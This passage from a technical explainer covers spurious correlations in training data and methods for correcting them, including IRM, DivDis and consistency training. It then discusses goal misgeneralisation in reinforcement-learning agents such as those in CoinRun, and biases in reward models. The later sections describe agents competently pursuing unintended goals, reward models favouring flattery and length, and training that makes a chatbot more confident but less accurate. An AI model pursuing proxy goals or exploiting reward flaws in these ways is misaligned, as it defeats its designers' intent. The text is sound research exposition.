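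minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (derivative of R_e(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

Φ now produces the prediction, and w is a single number that rescales it. If making the prediction more or less confident would reduce the loss in some environment, the derivative of that environment's loss with respect to w is not zero, and the penalty applies.

The standard example uses the coloured digits described earlier, in which a digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time. According to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), colour matches the label in 80% of the pictures in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in 10% of the test pictures. The best weight for colour is therefore ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first environment and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second, so no classifier that uses only colour is best in both. The best weight for shape is 1.10 in both.

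With cross-entropy, a colour classifier fitted to the combined data has a total loss of 0.85 and a penalty of 0.015λ. A shape classifier has a higher loss, 1.12, but no penalty. The shape classifier therefore has a lower IRMv1 objective than the colour classifier once λ is above about 19.

Later work found serious problems with the method. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that a simplified version of IRM finds the right answer for the coloured digits but learns a worse predictor than ordinary training does in another simple set of environments, where the inputs are two bits. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, when features combine non-linearly, a predictor can appear invariant in training and still fail badly in a new environment, unless the training environments cover the possible variation in the spurious features.

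*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested IRM on another set of coloured digits, using two ways of dividing them into environments. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either. Converting the pictures to grey worked perfectly, but only someone who already knows that colour is the problem would think to do it.

Even if its equations are solved perfectly, IRM works only if the spurious feature's relationship to the label varies between environments and the intended feature's stays the same. If every cow stands on grass in both countries, the background classifier is the best possible in both, so IRM won't reject it. In the pneumonia data, IRM would penalise the intended feature too. Mount Sinai's software counted possible cases as positive, so even genuine signs of the disease would relate differently to the label there than at the other hospitals.

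### Learning two rules and choosing between them

The methods so far produce a single classifier. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, instead train several that fit the data in different ways, and only then ask which one is right. Their method, DivDis, needs labelled training data and unlabelled examples from the setting where people will use the model. For the cows and camels, the unlabelled pictures would include some cows on sand and camels on grass. The method works as follows:

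1. Build one network with two or more "heads", which are separate final layers that each give an answer.
2. Train every head to label the training data correctly.
3. At the same time, train the heads to give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled pictures.
4. Find the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, and have a person label a few of them.
5. Keep the head that gets the most of these right.

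The third step measures dependence by mutual information, which for two heads is

I = Σ p(a, b) · ln[ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

where p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled pictures for which the first head answers a and the second answers b. Suppose all four combinations of animal and background are equally common. Two heads that both follow the animal have a mutual information of ln 2, or 0.69. If one follows the animal and the other the background, it is 0.

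Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because the second head could learn to reverse the first head's answer on every unlabelled picture. It would still be using the same feature, and the mutual information would still be 0.69. An optional extra term keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix, so that a head cannot become independent by answering "cow" to everything.

To test DivDis on strictly ambiguous data, Lee and colleagues removed every exception from the Waterbirds training set. Worst-group accuracy was then 7.0% for ordinary training, 26.5% for Just Train Twice and 47.1% for Group DRO, all below the 50% expected from guessing. DivDis reached 82.4%.

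The comparison is uneven, because the other three methods did not use the unlabelled pictures. A better control is an ensemble of two separately trained networks, from which the researchers chose one in the same way. The chosen network scored 36.0%, so labels for choosing a network are not enough if both networks have learned the background. DivDis with four labels also did better than last-layer retraining with 128.

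The unlabelled pictures show which features can vary separately, but not which rule is right. Choosing the pictures can require knowing about the shortcut already. In a test on chest X-rays, the researchers selected unlabelled images so that half contained a chest drain, which they could do only because somebody had noticed the drains. Even then, the AUC for collapsed lungs without a drain rose only from 0.717 to 0.737.

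DivDis can also miss the intended feature. In another test, each picture combined four images, and all four predicted the label. With four heads, the best accuracy was 99.4% for the handwritten digit and 75.1% for the house number, but only 66.1% for the item of clothing and 53.4% for the photograph, where guessing would give 50%. Labelling in the last step cannot select a rule that none of the heads has learned. On the ordinary CelebA task, which contains exceptions, DivDis reached only 55.0% worst-group accuracy, against 81.1% for Just Train Twice tuned with group labels.

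### Choosing what to ask

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples a person should label. This is most useful when conflict examples are rare, because a person who labels pictures at random could easily miss them all. If two classifiers have already learned the competing rules, any picture on which they disagree is a conflict example, and labeling one can be enough to tell which rule was meant.

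Lee and colleagues found that, on pictures pairing a digit with a vehicle, one chosen label was enough to pick the better head, while random selection took about 32. Half of those pictures were conflict examples, so five random labels would include at least one 97% of the time, which would be enough if the heads were perfect. But the heads made mistakes, so a single random label could favour the wrong head.

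A learner has to detect the ambiguity before it can request labels to resolve it. A single network can stay confident about conflict examples, so requesting labels for the pictures it is least confident about could miss them. Learning several rules first avoids this problem.

A language model could also ask whether it should sort the pictures by animal or by background. The answer can rule out many unwanted features at once, and the model doesn't need a conflict example. But the question has to mention the right features, and language models sometimes apply rules they cannot name. Like any instruction in a prompt, the answer also helps only if the model can detect the feature it refers to. The model could instead show the user a cow on sand and ask for a label. It then wouldn't have to name any features, although one label might fit several remaining rules.

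Whether it is worth interrupting the user with a question depends on how often the rules disagree. If two equally plausible rules give different answers for 5% of future inputs, choosing one at random will cause an average of 250 errors in 10,000 cases, which one correct answer from the user would prevent. Asking has no benefit if the rules disagree only on inputs that the model will never receive.

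### Methods that seem to add nothing

Some recent proposals rely on exceptions already in the training set and on an assumption about which feature is the shortcut, without using group labels or new data.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that networks across many datasets and architectures rely less on spurious features when training changes their weights in larger steps. The researchers assume that the intended feature predicts every training label and the spurious one does not. In their artificial datasets, the spurious feature failed to predict the label for 2.5 to 10% of the training examples. In their version of the stars and moons, for instance, 10% of the shapes appeared in the "wrong" quarters.

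They attribute the effect to confident mistakes on the exceptions. The formula for an example's push on the weights, 1/(1 + e^m), shows how this could work. Suppose 2.5% of the examples are exceptions, and a network that follows the shortcut has a margin m of 4 on ordinary examples and −4 on exceptions. The push is then 0.018 from each ordinary example and 0.982 from each exception. Weighted by share of the data, the total push is 0.018 from ordinary examples and 0.025 from exceptions, so training moves away from the shortcut. With margins of 2 and −2, the ordinary examples would have the larger total, 0.116 compared with 0.022. Large steps may help because they make the network confident sooner. Without exceptions, nothing pushes against the shortcut at any learning rate.

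Another approach is to prune the training set. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) select a small part of the data and train a network on it in the ordinary way. They found that standard measures of an example's difficulty mostly reflect the spurious feature, so a common bird on an unusual background can appear harder than an unusual bird on a common background.

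To separate the two kinds of difficulty, they first train a network that is meant to learn only the shortcut. After each pass through the data, they give every example a new weight:

weight = exp(−loss / median loss)

An example with a tenth of the median loss gets a weight of 0.90, and one with five times the median gets 0.007, so the first network learns mostly from easy examples. A second network then learns to predict what the first one cannot. The selection uses a difficulty score from each network. Training on a selected 10% of Waterbirds, or about 480 pictures, raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33 percentage points over ordinary training.

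The method assumes that the spurious feature is the easier one. For a simplified network, Fazla and Hashemi prove that the shortcut dominates early training if

β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and intended features and α is the share of examples that fit the shortcut. With α at 95%, the spurious feature has to be at least 1.11 times as strong as the intended one. If the intended feature is stronger, the two scores may switch roles. Pruning also cannot help when the data contain no exceptions, because every subset of a strictly ambiguous training set fits the same competing rules.

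### Can a model correct a shortcut by agreeing with itself?

Consistency training rewards a language model for giving similar answers across repeated samples or different forms of a question. If it reduced models' reliance on shortcuts, it would be a remedy that needs few or no human labels. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained the models on restaurant reviews in which a word such as "ambiance" correlated with particular ratings, then tested them on reviews where the correlation was reversed.

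Five of the methods tested have the model generate new training answers, for example by choosing the one it is most confident in or by revising a draft. These methods reduced reliance on the shortcut in 50% of 173 runs, as chance would produce, and the average changes were below 4 percentage points. Two other methods train the model to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue. One increased the rate of unwanted answers by an average of 9.5 points and the other reduced it by 13.2, but neither result was statistically significant. Effects varied so much between runs that the results do not rule out a benefit in particular cases.

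Majority voting should not be expected to help reliably, because a model that bases its rating on the word "ambiance" will tend to give the same rating each time it reads the review, even when that rating is wrong. Voting can make this worse, since it favors whichever rule the model already uses more often. If each of three independent answers follows the shortcut with probability 0.7, the majority follows it with probability 0.78. If the initial probability is 0.3, voting reduces it to 0.22.

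Africa and Mani prove that keeping the highest-scoring of several answers increases the share of bad answers if bad answers tend to score higher, and reduces it if good answers do. In most of their measurements, the score was almost unrelated to whether the answer was good, so selection could do little to change that share.

Requiring a model to respond consistently to variations of an input can help if somebody chooses the right variations. For example, requiring the same rating for a review with and without the word "ambiance" would discourage the model from using that word as a shortcut. The missing information comes from whoever chose to remove the word, because they had already decided that it should not affect the rating.

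### What each method needs

The last column of the table applies to training sets in which the shortcut never fails.

| Method | Information needed | Main assumption | Works with no exceptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training examples | The list includes every group that matters | No |
| Last-layer retraining | A small set with balanced groups | The network has learned the intended feature | Sometimes, if the balanced set comes from elsewhere |
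| Just Train Twice | Some group labels for choosing settings | The network learns the shortcut first | No |
| Invariant risk minimisation | The source of each example | Only the spurious relationship varies between sources | No |
| DivDis | Unlabelled conflict examples and a few labels | One head learns the intended feature | Yes |
| Active learning | Labels for chosen examples | The learner can find conflict examples | Yes, if the unlabelled data contain them |
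| Questions in words | The user's answer | The model can name and detect the feature | Yes |
| Large learning rates | Exceptions in the training set | The intended feature predicts better than the shortcut | No |
| Dataset pruning | Exceptions in the training set | The shortcut is easier to learn | No |
| Consistency training | Variations of the same input | The variations change only what should not matter | Only if they change the spurious feature |

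## What happens when ambiguous training data teach a goal instead of a label?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The reward serves the same purpose as labels in classification, and it can be ambiguous in the same way. If a coin is always at the end of the level during training, an agent earns the same reward whether it pursues the coin or the end of the level. The two goals lead to different behavior only when the coin is moved, and the agent may then skillfully pursue the goal its designers did not intend.

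### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past obstacles and enemies. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

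Agents missed the coin much less often when the researchers placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000), and less often still when they did so in a larger share of levels.

Counting collected coins is a poor way to detect the problem, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may just reflect its skill at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

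Armstrong and colleagues then used their company's proprietary method to produce two candidate reward functions, much as DivDis produces two classifiers. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures. This choice supplied information that the training levels lacked, and after further training the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

### What had the agents learned?

The CoinRun agents that went to the end of the level might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. Their agents had two parts, an actor that chose the actions and a critic that estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. But all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, so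 the actor and the critic had learned different shortcuts from the same rewards.

In another experiment, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency in their own mazes, where shape usually mattered more than colour. Influence also varied with the particular shape or colour, with crosses having the most and black the least. Neither result supports a general rule that agents prefer colour or shape.

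An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a useful step towards the reward. In a game with keys and chests, agents received a reward for each chest they opened, and opening one used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless.

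### Defining goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines goal misgeneralisation as behaviour in a new setting that fits a goal other than the intended one, even though the system has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal. A system counts as having a capability if a little further training would bring it out. Its behaviour fits a goal if it performs well at that goal, whether or not it represents the goal internally.

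In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, an expert partner visited them in the right order, so the agent earned rewards by following it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that used a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner just as competently and collected penalties.

Goal misgeneralisation differs from specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the designers' reward and so scores well on it. In CoinRun, the reward was correct throughout, and an agent that runs past the coin scores badly.

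### How rare can the conflict levels be?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally explains why a few exceptions may not be enough. A proxy goal is an unintended goal that usually leads to the same behaviour as the intended one. Suppose an agent's total reward in a level, called its return, lies between 0 and 1. A level distinguishes the two goals if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall short of the best possible return by more than a threshold C.

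Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the goals. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training accepts any agent within ε of the best average return, it can accept this agent when α is no larger than ε. For example, with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average in training. If 90% of the levels after training distinguish the goals and C = 0.8, the same agent's average return can be more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 below the best.

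The theorem describes what training permits, which may differ from what happens. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made a large difference. But in a maze where the cheese had always been in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread it over a fairly large region before agents stopped relying on location. This may be because an agent that heads for the corner first loses little reward when the cheese is only a few squares away.

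Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning the largest gap between the best possible return and its own. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is far from the corner, so training would concentrate on those levels. This resembles Group DRO but doesn't require a list of groups. The researchers prove that an agent within ε of the best worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best return after any shift among the available levels. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than training on randomly drawn levels, though they sometimes still failed. The approach requires access to the conflict levels and a reward that is correct in them.

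### Learning a reward from comparisons

The reward models that developers use to train chatbots learn from pairs of answers that people have compared. The usual model gives each answer a score r and predicts that people will prefer answer 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Suppose the score is w_q times an answer's quality plus w_l times its length. If the better answer in every pair is also longer, and by the same amount on these scales, then

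r₁ − r₂ = (w_q + w_l) · (difference in quality)

The comparisons determine only the sum of the weights. A model with weights of 2 for quality and 0 for length predicts every comparison exactly as well as one with a weight of 1 for each. The two models give different scores to an answer that somebody has padded without improving it.

In real comparisons, length, formatting and agreement with the user can all accompany the answers people choose, though the ambiguity is less strict than this. Bharadwaj and colleagues made controlled pairs of answers and found that having more of a feature correlated, on average, at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The models therefore tended to reward features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

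Their correction reduced disagreement with people on average, but the effect varied by feature.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The two increases are overcorrections. Before the correction, the reward models chose lists about as often as people did and flattery less often. In the new training pairs, the answer with the added feature was always the worse one, so training pushed against the feature whether or not the model had overvalued it.

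The direction of a bias can also depend on the task. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer answers to mathematical problems, so a general length penalty would make that bias worse.

### Penalising length

A biased reward model does more damage when developers use it to train a chatbot. Training raises the chatbot's scores while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In theory, the best balance gives each answer a probability proportional to

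(original probability) · e^(r/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, an undeserved bonus of 0.3 for padding multiplies the odds of a padded answer by e³, or about 20. A small error in the scores can become a strong habit.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of subtracting a length penalty from the reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model four times at each of three penalty strengths, including zero. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty caused neither change.

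Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training had begun to push the model towards confidence instead of length. A more direct explanation may be that shorter answers have less room for qualifications or for working towards the right answer. Either way, someone who measured only length would have counted the correction as a success.

Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers would not reliably reveal the problem either. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such tests can give identical results whether a correction works, shifts the bias to another feature, or overcorrects and makes the chatbot worse. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer, because the outcome also depends on which chatbot the developers then train. They surveyed 30 published studies of corrections, and none reported enough evidence to show that its correction worked. They recommend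 training a chatbot with the corrected reward and measuring the length of its answers along with other features, such as confidence and flattery.

### How far does the comparison with classification go?

The CoinRun agents and the network that sorted stars and moons failed for much the same reasons. In each case, two rules fit the training data, the learner's inductive bias favoured one of them, and researchers found out which one by moving an object. Researchers can test reward models the same way, using a padded answer of lower quality as a conflict example.

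The comparison with classifiers is weaker when it comes to how the data arise. An agent's actions affect what it sees and therefore what it can learn, whereas a classifier's answer does not change which photograph comes next. *Goal Misgeneralization* illustrates this with an agent that earns rewards by chopping down trees in a world that never resets. The trees grow back more slowly when few remain. While the agent was unskilled, trees stayed plentiful, and chopping as fast as possible was a good rule. As it became more skilled, it cut down nearly all of them. The early data could not have shown the conflict between chopping quickly and keeping a supply of trees, because the agent's own improvement created it. A chatbot trained on a reward model's scores can similarly start producing answers unlike any that people compared when the reward model's training data were collected.

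When agents learn several tasks in sequence, the order also matters. Brown and Young trained agents to find one object in a maze and then another. The agents kept some preference for the first object's features even when the second object had none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned much less about the second object's other feature, which resembles the blocking effect in rats. Swapping the order could change the final preferences considerably.

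### Does it help to call this a goal?

A sceptic could say that goal misgeneralisation is just shortcut learning under a more alarming name, and that the word "goal" adds little. On this view, "moves right" describes the CoinRun agent well enough, and the permeable wall showed that it predicts the agent's behaviour better than "tries to reach the wall" does. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* is also so broad that an image classifier's shortcut counts as a goal.

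Langosco and colleagues reply that how an agent fails matters in practice, because an agent that breaks down in a new setting can cause accidents, but one that stays competent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. They also propose telling the two apart by comparing how well a recorded path fits an agent pursuing some goal with how well it fits a fixed rule that reacts only to the agent's immediate surroundings. In a simple grid, a path to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, while a path that imitated a breakdown had a probability of about 7%. But they constructed these paths by hand, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

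Brown and Young provide better evidence that goals can be a useful description. They gave 108 trained agents choices between pairs of objects, covering all 276 pairs that 24 objects can form. They then assigned each object a score for each agent, with the probability of choosing A over B given by

1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

In 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Training did not require this consistency, since the agents only ever had one object to find at a time.

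The result supports using goals to summarise behaviour, but it is little evidence of what is inside the network. An agent that simply added up its responses to an object's shape and colour could choose just as consistently. Saying that the CoinRun agent has a goal adds little to saying that it moves right, because it did that in every level. The word "goal" is more useful for Brown and Young's agents, because a few scores predict their choices in many situations they never met in training.
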